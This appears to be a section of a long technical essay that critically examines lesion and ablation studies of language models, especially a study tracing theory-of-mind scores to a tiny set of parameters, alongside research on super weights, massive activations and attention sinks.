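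Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For some of the rest, removal stopped only one game, so by the usual reasoning they would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

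No transistor is dedicated to a particular game. Transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game may happen to depend on one of those operations. Jonas and Kording note that testing other games would probably have changed which transistors seemed specific to one game. Similarly, an attention head could seem specific to beliefs if researchers compared false-belief stories only with sums. Sahin and colleagues used a much better comparison, stories about outdated photographs.

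Neuropsychologists look for a stronger pattern called a double dissociation, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* illustrates with language. Patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while those with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. If each kind of damage spares the other ability, the results can't be explained just by one ability being more fragile or one kind of damage being more severe. The worked example shows this pattern, since removing P and Q harms only beliefs and removing N harms only sums.

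Even this pattern doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations can arise in artificial networks with distributed processing. David Plaut argued this in 1995 using a simulated network for reading words. Damage in one place impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage elsewhere did the reverse. Both types of word relied on the same parts of the network to different degrees, and no part was dedicated to either type.

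Removing parts is still informative if the controls are good. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* accepts that lesions can't establish necessity when their effects change over time or depend on context, or when several circuits can do the same job. But it argues that researchers can sometimes infer necessity when the link between damage and symptom is stable over time and doesn't vary between people. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, whose selective problems with verbal short-term memory matched selective damage to her brain. It argues that some functions are separable and that combining evidence from patients and healthy people can show which ones, but it doesn't assume that all complex abilities are separable.

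Language models satisfy some of these conditions better than brains do. A model with fixed parameters doesn't recover after part of it is removed. Researchers can also restore the missing part, remove a different one and ask the same questions again. Redundancy and context remain problems, but researchers can test for them by removing suspected backups together and by varying the stories.

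## What did the study that traced social reasoning to 0.001% of parameters find?

Wu and colleagues posted the preprint *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* in April 2025, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study that August as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. The researchers looked for individual parameters, not attention heads or directions in the activations. In the preprint, altering a tiny fraction of the parameters lowered scores on Kosinski's belief stories in models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while altering the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. The targeted change also made most of the models worse at copying text and answering academic questions, so whether those parameters are specific to social reasoning depends largely on how these losses compare.

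### How the method chooses parameters

The researchers wrote their own stories with the same structure as Kosinski's, including false-belief stories and true-belief controls, and completed each with the right answer. They then measured how strongly the model's error on the last token depended on each parameter. The error, or loss, is $\ell_i = -\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right last token of story $i$. The gradient $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which this loss changes as parameter $\theta_j$ changes. A parameter's sensitivity score is its average squared gradient over the $n$ stories:

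$$\hat F_{jj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2$$

These scores form the diagonal of what statisticians call the empirical Fisher matrix. The reason for using squares comes from a standard approximation. If each parameter changes by $\delta_j$, the average loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j \bar g_j\,\delta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} H_{jk}\,\delta_j\delta_k$$

where $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient and $H_{jk}$ are the second derivatives of the loss. Late in training the average gradients should be close to zero, because otherwise training would still be reducing the loss. That leaves the second sum. Wu and colleagues use the Fisher matrix as an estimate of $H$ and ignore its off-diagonal entries, which were orders of magnitude smaller than the diagonal ones in samples from Llama-3-8B. The expected damage from changing one parameter is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat F_{jj}\,\delta_j^2$.

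The procedure has four steps:

1. Within each weight matrix, take the fraction $\kappa$ of parameters with the highest scores on the belief stories.
2. Score the parameters again on C4, a large collection of web text, this time using the loss at every token, and take the top fraction $\kappa$ of those.
3. Cross off the first list every parameter that also appears on the second.
4. Set each parameter still on the first list to the average of the unselected parameters in its matrix.

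The researchers added the second and third steps because altering the whole first list raised the model's perplexity considerably. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

The researchers tried 25 values of $\kappa$, from 2 to 50 parameters per million, and reported the one that most lowered each model's score on the belief stories. For Llama-3-8B this was 30 per million, or about 240,000 of its eight billion parameters before the crossing-off. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 2 per million, or about 6,000. The headline figure of 0.001% is 10 per million, but the reported $\kappa$ was higher in 10 of the 14 models that use RoPE, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

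The selected parameters are spread across the model. Because the method selects within each matrix, they can come from all seven kinds of weight matrix in all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. A query matrix in that model has about 16.8 million entries, of which $\kappa$ selects about 500. Within a matrix, the selected entries cluster. The preprint's figures imply that they lie in about 40 of the query matrix's 4,096 rows or columns, whereas 500 entries scattered at random would fall in several hundred.

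### What the sensitivity scores pick up

The first list of parameters comes from both false-belief and true-belief stories, and the second comes from web text, so the procedure never compares the two kinds of story. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves parameters that matter more for finishing a short story with the right object or place than for continuing an ordinary web page. Nearly every story in the test requires the model to retrieve a particular noun from several sentences back, which most tokens on a web page don't require. The remaining parameters could therefore be largely ones for retrieving things from the text, whether or not anyone in the story has a belief about them.

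The work on attention heads makes this a realistic worry. Sahin and colleagues included a control story with no believer and no photograph, in which the model only had to say where something was. The heads that retrieved the answer in the control story were nearly the same as in the belief stories (r = 0.91).

The subtraction can also miss some of the matrix's most important parameters for language in general, because it removes a parameter only if it is also among the top few per 100,000 for web text. If $\kappa$ is 3 per 100,000, for example, a parameter that ranks in the top 2 per 100,000 for belief stories but only the top 4 per 100,000 for web text stays on the list as specific to theory of mind.

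Squared gradients also give most weight to the stories the model gets wrong. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit is −0.01. If it gives the word a probability of 0.2, the gradient is −0.8, and its square is 6,400 times as large. The ranking may therefore reflect the stories a model fails more than how it solves the others. The assumption that average gradients are close to zero is also doubtful, because it holds for the text a model was trained on but not necessarily for puzzles it often gets wrong.

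### Scores before and after

The test used Kosinski's stories, with three true-belief controls for each type. The controls for the transfer stories are like the ones about James and his keys. In the controls for the contents stories, the bag has a correct label, somebody tells Sam what is inside, or she looks inside.

The table gives the percentage-point change in each score after the alteration, calculated from the scores in the preprint. The two DeepSeek models are small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Jamba, in the last row, does not use RoPE.

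| Model | κ per 100,000 | False belief, contents | False belief, transfer | Average of six controls | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | −34.0 | −28.0 | −6.6 | +21% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.2 | +8.5 | −4.0 | −12.9 | −1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | −1.5 | −7.0 | −11.4 | +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | −38.5 | −36.5 | −10.2 | +16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.4 | −3.0 | −8.5 | −14.2 | +7% |
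| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5.0 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −20.3 | +12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | −11.0 | −6.0 | −7.4 | +1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.2 | −6.0 | −4.5 | −10.7 | +3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.0 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −22.5 | +8% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3.4 | +5.0 | −12.0 | −18.9 | +12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | −30.0 | −30.0 | −21.3 | +19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.6 | +36.0 | +2.5 | −6.6 | +10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.8 | −11.5 | −6.5 | −5.3 | +10% |
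| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | −6.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 | +13% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 0.4 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −1% |

If the parameters mattered specifically for false beliefs, false-belief scores should fall further than control scores. They fell much further in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but control scores fell further in 9 of the 14 RoPE models. Across all 14, false-belief scores fell by an average of 8.7 points and control scores by 12.7. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B account for most of the false-belief losses, which averaged about 2 points in the other eleven models.

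The controls don't necessarily test theory of mind, because a model can answer them correctly by reporting where the object is and ignoring the character's true belief. In the preprint's example of a story without a transfer, James puts his keys in the drawer and his wife leaves them there, so the drawer is the only place the story mentions. Scores on this control fell by 8.4 points on average, almost as much as scores on false beliefs. Scores fell by 11 points on the control with the correctly labelled bag, where the label, the contents and Sam's belief all agree.

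Two of the instruction-tuned models improved on false beliefs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 87.5% to 96% on the contents stories, but fell from 41% to 17% when Sam could look inside the bag and from 89.5% to 66.5% when someone told her what was in it. It seems to have become more likely to name what was on the label, whatever Sam knew. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the same pattern, rising from 18.5% to 54.5% on false beliefs and falling from 77% to 40% when Sam was told. Even the most harmful of the 25 settings barely changed Qwen's average over all eight scores, which went from 38.25% to 38.13%.

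The intact models did poorly on these stories. On average, they answered correctly 30% of the time when James watches his wife move the keys, 33% when he misses the move, and 59% when nobody moves them. These low scores suggest that the models often wrote something other than the expected word, which can happen when they are free to complete the text in any way. The scores also mean that many of the models had little ability to distinguish what James knew from what he didn't, so the alteration can't have removed much of that ability.

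Each score also covers only about 40 closely related stories, even counting the reversed versions. The researchers ran each experiment five times, but this only reduces the noise from sampling the models' answers. Differences of a few points in single scores therefore mean little.

### How much general damage there was

Wu and colleagues describe the changes in perplexity as marginal. In Llama-3-8B, the alteration raised perplexity from 6.14 to 7.46. The intact Llama-3.2-3B, which has less than half as many parameters, has a perplexity of 7.82, so the rise covers about four fifths of the gap between the two intact models. The three models whose false-belief performance fell most also had the three largest percentage rises in perplexity.

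However, Llama-3-8B lost more on false beliefs than general damage alone would explain. After the alteration, its average over the eight scores was 49.0%, close to the intact 3B model's 50.6%, but its false-belief scores were much lower, at 32% and 20% compared with the 3B model's 59% and 31%.

The researchers also tested copying. They asked models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens and found that most of the altered models did worse, particularly on the longer passages. They call the ability involved contextual localisation. Their score for an input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an output $Y$ is

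$$S = \frac{|\{x_i \mid x_i \in Y\}|}{n}$$

which is the share of the input's tokens that appear anywhere in the output. A model that reproduced every word in reverse order would score 100%. The score can therefore detect that a model has lost the content of a passage, but it can't detect that it has lost track of where the words were, and the explanation that the researchers propose is about position.

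Most of the altered models also did worse on MMLU's academic questions. Scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios. They fell less in high-school mathematics and global facts, and sometimes improved. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the parameters matter most for abilities related to theory of mind. Business ethics and moral scenarios often involve what people intend or know, but recognising a logical fallacy has little to do with anyone's beliefs. All of these subjects involve reading a description closely, and the damage that impairs copying would impair that too.

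### The comparisons behind the result

The researchers chose $\kappa$ using the same test scores they then reported, which inevitably exaggerates the losses somewhat. Even if none of the 25 settings had any effect, the lowest of 25 independent measurements would on average fall about two standard deviations below the mean. If repeated measurements of a model's average score had a standard deviation of 2 points, this alone would produce an apparent loss of about 4 points. It would not explain the 23-point loss in Qwen2.5-7B, but it could account for much of the smaller losses. Choosing $\kappa$ on one half of the stories and reporting results on the other half would solve the problem.

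The random control is also weak, because changing randomly chosen parameters was unlikely to do much harm. The expected damage from altering a parameter grows with the square of the change, $\delta_j^2$. Setting a parameter to the matrix average changes a large weight a lot and a typical weight hardly at all. The weights that the method selected in the query and key matrices were notably larger than those in other matrices, while a random choice consists mostly of small weights with low sensitivity. The control shows that the model can tolerate changes to most sets of 240,000 parameters, but not that the selected set has a special connection with beliefs.

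A better control would match the random parameters to the selected ones by size, matrix and layer. An even better one would repeat the whole procedure on another task that requires careful reading, such as stories about outdated photographs or arithmetic word problems, and compare how changing each set of parameters affects each task. If changing the parameters selected for the photograph stories lowered false-belief scores just as much, the parameters selected for theory of mind would not be specific to it, even if they were necessary for it.

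The comparison with Jamba is only weak evidence for the claim about RoPE. No value of $\kappa$ lowered Jamba's average on the belief stories, and higher values seemed to improve it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of RoPE, but Jamba differs from the other models in many other ways. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which only one layer in eight uses attention and the others are Mamba layers, so there are few query and key matrices to damage. Half of its layers also contain 16 alternative feed-forward blocks. Each token passes through only two of these, so damage to one block affects only some tokens. The original model has 52 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for any given token. Any of these differences could make Jamba more robust.

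While developing Jamba, Lieber and colleagues found that it did not need RoPE, because its Mamba layers made explicit positional information unnecessary. Comparing two versions of the same architecture, one with RoPE and one without, would be much cleaner.

Jamba also raises a problem for the proposed link between copying and social reasoning. Even when intact, it became much worse at repeating text as passages got longer. Yet it averaged 61.8% on the belief stories, almost the same as Llama-3-8B's 61.7%. A model can evidently match Llama-3-8B on this test while being poor at copying, although it may do so in a different way.

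### From RoPE to the first token

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to distorted queries and keys. Models with RoPE rotate the coordinates of these vectors in pairs, and a few pairs, usually slowly rotating ones, contain much larger activations than the rest. The selected parameters cluster where they influence those pairs. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, for example, both the large activations and the selected parameters are most common around pair 39 or 40 of 64. Altering the parameters distorts the large activations, which changes how well the queries match the key of the first token in the text.

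The first token matters because it usually acts as an attention sink, which means it receives a head's attention when nothing in the text is useful to that head. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that this token's key points in an unusual direction, at a small angle to most queries, so it attracts attention even though the key is short. Its value vector is also small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. According to Wu and colleagues, the alteration turns the first token's key away from the queries, the attention moves to words that shouldn't receive it, and the model understands the text less well.

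Other work provides good support for the first link in this chain. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found unusually large values in the queries and keys of models with RoPE but not in GPT-2 and OPT, which encode position differently. Zirui Liu is an author of both papers. When they replaced the large values with averages while Llama-3-8B read a prompt, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 4%, and it could no longer find a number hidden in a long text. Replacing other values had almost no effect. Accuracy on factual questions, such as which country a city is in, fell less, from 99.4% to 88.2%.

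These results make the RoPE account more plausible and the link with social reasoning less special, because none of the tasks in Jin and colleagues' study involves beliefs. If the parameters that Wu and colleagues altered support the same large values, altering them should damage nearly every ability that requires a model to use what it has just read. The damage in Jin and colleagues' experiment may have been even more general. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell to 11%, far below guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

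The other evidence on RoPE is smaller in scale. Africa (2026), in *Massive Activations in DroPE*, compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B with a version from which other researchers had removed RoPE before training it a little further. Disrupting the large values reduced the ordinary model's success at finding hidden numbers from 100% to zero, while the version without RoPE stayed at 60%. The two models are better matched than those in the Jamba comparison, but the test was informal and used only 20 hidden numbers and one pair of models. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) reports that a model with RoPE did nearly all of its processing for a position-sensitive task in one attention head of the first layer, while a model without any position encoding spread the processing out. RoPE may therefore make models more dependent on a few parts.

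It is less clear that the damage is to information about position. According to the preprint's formula, pair 40 takes about 5,000 tokens to complete a full turn, so it rotates only about 7 degrees over a 100-token story and hardly distinguishes one word position from another. Jin and colleagues also argue that the slowly rotating pairs in RoPE carry comparatively little information about position. Damaging them may stop a query from finding a word by its content, which would hurt copying and belief stories just as much.

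### How far the attention moves

The preprint gives average lengths and angles for queries and keys in the altered model, at positions where the attention sink had shifted. It says RoPE narrows the angle between the query and the first token's key, but in its figures the angle widens slightly, from 66.35 to 66.46 degrees. The alteration then widens it to 69.22 degrees. This is closer to a right angle, as the researchers write, but the change is small.

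Even so, the effect on attention could be considerable, because the softmax magnifies differences. From the average lengths and angles, one can estimate the raw attention score for each kind of key:

$$\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\angle(q,k)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

With $d_h = 128$, this gives the first token a score of about 1.9 before the alteration and 1.6 afterwards, while an average other token goes from about −3.1 to −2.3. The first token's advantage shrinks from 5.0 to 3.8, so it receives about 46 times as much attention as another token instead of about 145 times. This calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they belonged to a single query, but it supports the claim that the sink weakens. It also suggests that about two thirds of the change comes from the other tokens' keys, which are five times as long as the first token's. The researchers' emphasis on the first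 token's key may therefore be misplaced.

The researchers counted a sink as shifted if its attention changed by more than 0.01, and more than 30% of the sinks in layer 10 did. This threshold is low, so a first token whose share of attention fell from 60% to 58.5% would count.

Attention sinks also don't depend on RoPE. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six ways of handling position, including no positional encoding, and found sinks in all of them. Sinks were least common with RoPE, at 18% of heads, compared with 20% to 36% for the others. In GPT-2, which doesn't use RoPE, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to three interacting components, each of which is missing from some other models that still have sinks. Different architectures must therefore produce sinks in different ways, so the account of Wu and colleagues could be right about Llama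 without applying to language models in general.

The final step, from a weaker sink to worse comprehension, is the least certain. Gu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model using a different form of attention that largely prevented sinks, and it predicted text almost as well as the ordinary version. They left open whether sinks help with other tasks. A model that has learned to rely on its sinks may still perform worse when they are disturbed, but Wu and colleagues did not test this separately. Their alteration changed the large activations, the sinks and the test scores all at once. One could test whether the change in the sinks causes the losses by restoring the original attention to the first token in the altered model and checking whether the false-belief scores recover.

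The preprint also presents its findings as insights into how models acquire social reasoning, but it studies only finished models. The attention sinks, at least, probably form long before the ability does. In Gu and colleagues' training runs, they appeared after one or two billion tokens. They also exist in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which never rises above chance on false-belief stories.

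### What the study does have going for it

The method finds parameters that affect the test scores, using stories that aren't in the test. Thirteen of the 14 RoPE models lost at least 6 points on the average of the eight scores, and the mean loss across all 14 was about 12. Selecting $\kappa$ on the test can't plausibly explain such a consistent effect, or the losses of more than 25 points on both false-belief scores in three models.

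The best evidence that the effect is more than a general decline in language ability comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B. Both had a $\kappa$ of 2 per million, the lowest value the researchers tried. Their average scores fell by 9 and 8 points, while their perplexity hardly changed. The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before but had become worse at answering questions about a story. However, perplexity is averaged over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict from the words just before them, so it could stay almost the same even if a model had a serious problem using information from further back.

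Wu and colleagues' abstract mentions the damage to copying and language understanding in the same sentence as the effect on theory of mind. They call the parameters "ToM-sensitive", which is accurate if it means only that changing the parameters affects theory-of-mind scores. On this reading, social reasoning in these models depends on a few parameters because reading comprehension does. That is a useful finding about how fragile the models are, even if the parameters have no special role in reasoning about minds.

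### How the claim grew

Wu later went further in the December 2025 talk, describing the aim as isolating parameters "exclusive to ToM reasoning", referring to them as "social circuits", and calling the change in attention a collapse of the sink. The scores on true-belief controls, copying and MMLU all count against "exclusive", and "collapse" overstates a change from 66 to 69 degrees.

Stevens Institute of Technology's press release, *Mind Readers* (2025), reported that models use "a small, specialized set of internal connections to handle social reasoning". Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* called these connections a "small, specialised internal circuit". Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, wrote that the ability "originates from" a small subset of parameters, and took the random control as evidence that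 these parameters have a specialised function. But the article also reported the damage to other abilities, and noted that the study covered only false-belief tasks and that the apparent skill may come from more basic mechanisms for handling language.

"Originates" is the hardest of these words to defend. A car won't start without its battery cable, but its speed doesn't originate in the cable. The study shows that some models score worse when these parameters change, but not that the parameters produce the answers.

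Stevens Institute of Technology also quotes Zhaozhuo Xu, one of the study's senior researchers, as hoping that models could save energy by activating only the parameters "in charge of a specific task". This would work only if the selected parameters could do the task with most of the others switched off, which the researchers didn't test. In every experiment, at least 99.99% of the model's parameters kept their original values.

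## Why can changing a few parameters do so much damage?

Setting one particular parameter to zero stops Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, from writing intelligible text. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this parameter a super weight. Without it, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70% to 35%. On the benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. When the researchers kept the super weight and instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

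The super weight in Llama-7B matters because almost everything else in the model depends on something it produces, not because that single parameter stores the model's grammar and general knowledge. Researchers understand fairly well how the weight affects the model's output.

### From one weight to every word

The super weight sits in the third layer's $W_{\text{Down}}$, the matrix that turns neuron values back into a residual-stream vector. Each output of that matrix is a sum over the neurons:

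$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$$

Usually many small terms contribute to the sum. But at one token position, one neuron takes an unusually large value, and the super weight multiplies it. When $x_k$ and $W_{jk}$ are both far larger than their neighbours, their product dominates the sum, so $y_j \approx W_{jk}x_k$. The layer adds this large value to the residual stream. Later layers add comparatively little to the same coordinate, so it stays about the same size through most of the model. Removing the super weight shrank this value by 75%.

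Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described such numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. The paper found that they stay largely constant whatever the input, so they carry little information about whether the model is processing a story about James's keys or a recipe.

It can still affect everything, because the model normalises the residual stream before every block, not only before it computes the logits. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, the result is

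$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose $h$ has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and all the others equal to 1 or −1. After normalisation, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.03 in size. If the large entry drops to 500, the others become about four times as large as before. If it drops to 0, they become about 31 times as large. The next block receives a very different vector at that position, although only one entry of $h$ has changed.

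In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the whole process in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values, and a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the early block is the second layer's feed-forward block, where Yu and colleagues also found that model's super weight. Between the early and late blocks, normalisation turns the affected tokens, typically the first one in the text, into nearly constant vectors. These vectors work like extra parameters because their keys and values are almost the same for every text. Attention heads can then use those tokens as attention sinks.

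The main visible effect of removing the super weight is that the model favours function words and punctuation. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while a full stop became five times as likely and a comma ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

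The huge activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation by hand, they recovered about 42% of the lost average accuracy. That figure may be too high because the table may contain a copying error. Two of the seven scores in this condition match the intact model's to the second decimal place, although perplexity was still 721. On the other five benchmarks, the recovery was about 31%.

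Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. In five other models they chose weights by size alone, and removing those had no measurable effect. They conclude that not every model has super weights, but the second test may have picked the wrong weights, since the largest are often harmless. Yu and colleagues instead find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations.

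### An accident of training

Which coordinates become so important seems to depend largely on chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared the three largest coordinates in each of three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. No coordinate was in the top three of more than one copy. In the copy they followed through training, the final top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, so the rest of the network had almost all of training to adapt to them.

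The trained Llama-7B depends on its super weight, but language models in general don't need one, and they can be built to work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed these activations by changing how the model normalises its vectors, and the resulting models predicted text as well as before. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that explicit mechanisms can replace the constant bias that tokens with massive activations supply.

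Newer designs have similar weak points. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that a very small number of these experts are pivotal.

### Neurons that cover for one another

A bottleneck can also have backups, like parts P and Q in the earlier worked example. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal wrecks a model. They added random noise to an input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and set them to zero, starting with the largest change, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. By "neuron" they seem to mean any single output of a component, and most of those they found were outputs of $W_{\text{Down}}$. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters,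 the sets contained 3 to 45 neurons.

For two small models with four critical neurons each, they tested every possible combination. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
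| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The paper describes the final jump as five to six orders of magnitude, but the figures give factors of about 88,000 and 29,000, so "four to five" is more accurate.

The four neurons look much more redundant than interdependent, since any one of them is nearly enough by itself. Qin and colleagues suggest that they form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but then removing any one of them should break the circuit.

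Normalisation could produce this pattern, though this is a guess about the mechanism. Suppose the vector in the earlier example had four entries of 2,000 instead of one. Removing three of them would only double the size of the small entries after normalisation, but removing the fourth as well would multiply them by another 31. The researchers argue that the critical neurons are not just outliers in size, because the results were the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't rule out size as the explanation, because a huge activation remains huge at any precision.

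In three models with about 70 billion parameters, removing the critical neurons reduced scores on seven benchmarks, from programming to graduate-level science, to zero. The science benchmark is multiple-choice, and guessing would score above zero, so the models must have stopped giving usable answers. They would presumably have scored zero on false-belief stories too, and a researcher who tested only those stories could have wrongly concluded that the neurons were specific to theory of mind.

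### Very large values in queries and keys

Damage to queries and keys is somewhat more selective. The large values that Jin and colleagues studied are different from massive activations, which affect only a few tokens. They measured the size of each coordinate $d$ of each head $h$ over all $S$ tokens of a prompt:

$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{S} Q_{s,h,d}^2}$$

A value counts as massive if it is more than five times the head's average. These values appear from the first layer onwards and in similar coordinates across heads.

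Unusually large coordinates matter because they dominate the dot product of the query and key vectors. If one coordinate is ten times larger than the rest in both vectors, it contributes 100 times as much to that product as any other. Replacing it with an average removes much of the attention head's ability to distinguish one word from another.

When Jin and colleagues disrupted these values, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost as much as Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81.3% to 15.1% in Gemma and from 86.6% to 16.1% in Qwen, and neither model could reliably find a number hidden in irrelevant text.

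The models lost less of their ability to recall stored facts. Averaged over five sets of questions, the three models' scores fell from between 90% and 95% to about 74%. However, these were yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get 50%. Relative to that baseline, the models lost between 38% and 47% of their factual recall. They lost nearly all of their ability to find the hidden number, so the contrast is real, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

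Some of the damage had little to do with retrieving details. When the researchers asked Gemma to classify a film review, it generated, "It seems like you're exploring the idea of making a movie!" Llama's perplexity roughly doubled on the mathematics problems and rose from 8 to 113 on the reviews.

Another test provides better evidence that the disruption mainly affects the use of context. The researchers told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still a city in the United States, counting the real-world answer as correct. Intact Llama and Qwen models scored about 50% on questions like this because the false context misled them. Disrupting the massive values raised their scores well above 50%. General damage would not normally raise a score, so the altered models were probably ignoring the context and answering from what they had learned in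 training.

This offers a general explanation for losses on story tasks, because a model can't recall where James left his keys from stored facts and has to use the story. It also fits the wider losses that Wu and colleagues found, without assuming that the parameters they studied have any special connection with reasoning about minds.

The same reasoning applies to Yuheng Wu's warning that compression could wipe out social reasoning. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of storing Llama-3-8B's numbers less precisely. The two that protect unusually large values preserved performance on all the tasks. With the third, which doesn't, mathematics scores fell to about 75% of their usual level, while factual recall was largely unaffected. Compression that doesn't protect large values may well harm belief reasoning, but it would probably also lower scores on tests of mathematics or reading.

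### The best case for damage to one ability

The strongest evidence that removing a few parameters can hit one ability much harder than others concerns programming. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, scored every parameter $\theta$ in a model's layers on a collection of code, and again on Wikipedia articles:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_{D}\Big|\,\theta \sum_{x\in D}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta}\Big|$$

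Here $D$ is the set of texts in one programming language or one human language, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$. Multiplying a parameter by its gradient roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the parameter were zero. The researchers took the top 0.5% of parameters for code, removed any that were also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia, and set the remaining code parameters to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this "coding region" contains about 24 million parameters, or about 0.3% of the model.

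Their control is much stronger than Wu and colleagues' random one because it removes the same number of parameters from each weight matrix, with a matching distribution of sizes, and takes none from the coding region. The table shows the results for HumanEval (164 Python problems), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage) and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

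| Model | Parameters removed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
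| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Matched control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Matched control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

The test used Python, but the code collection contained ten other programming languages and no Python, so the region isn't specific to Python. The control shows that removing the same number of parameters of the same size from elsewhere doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to program.

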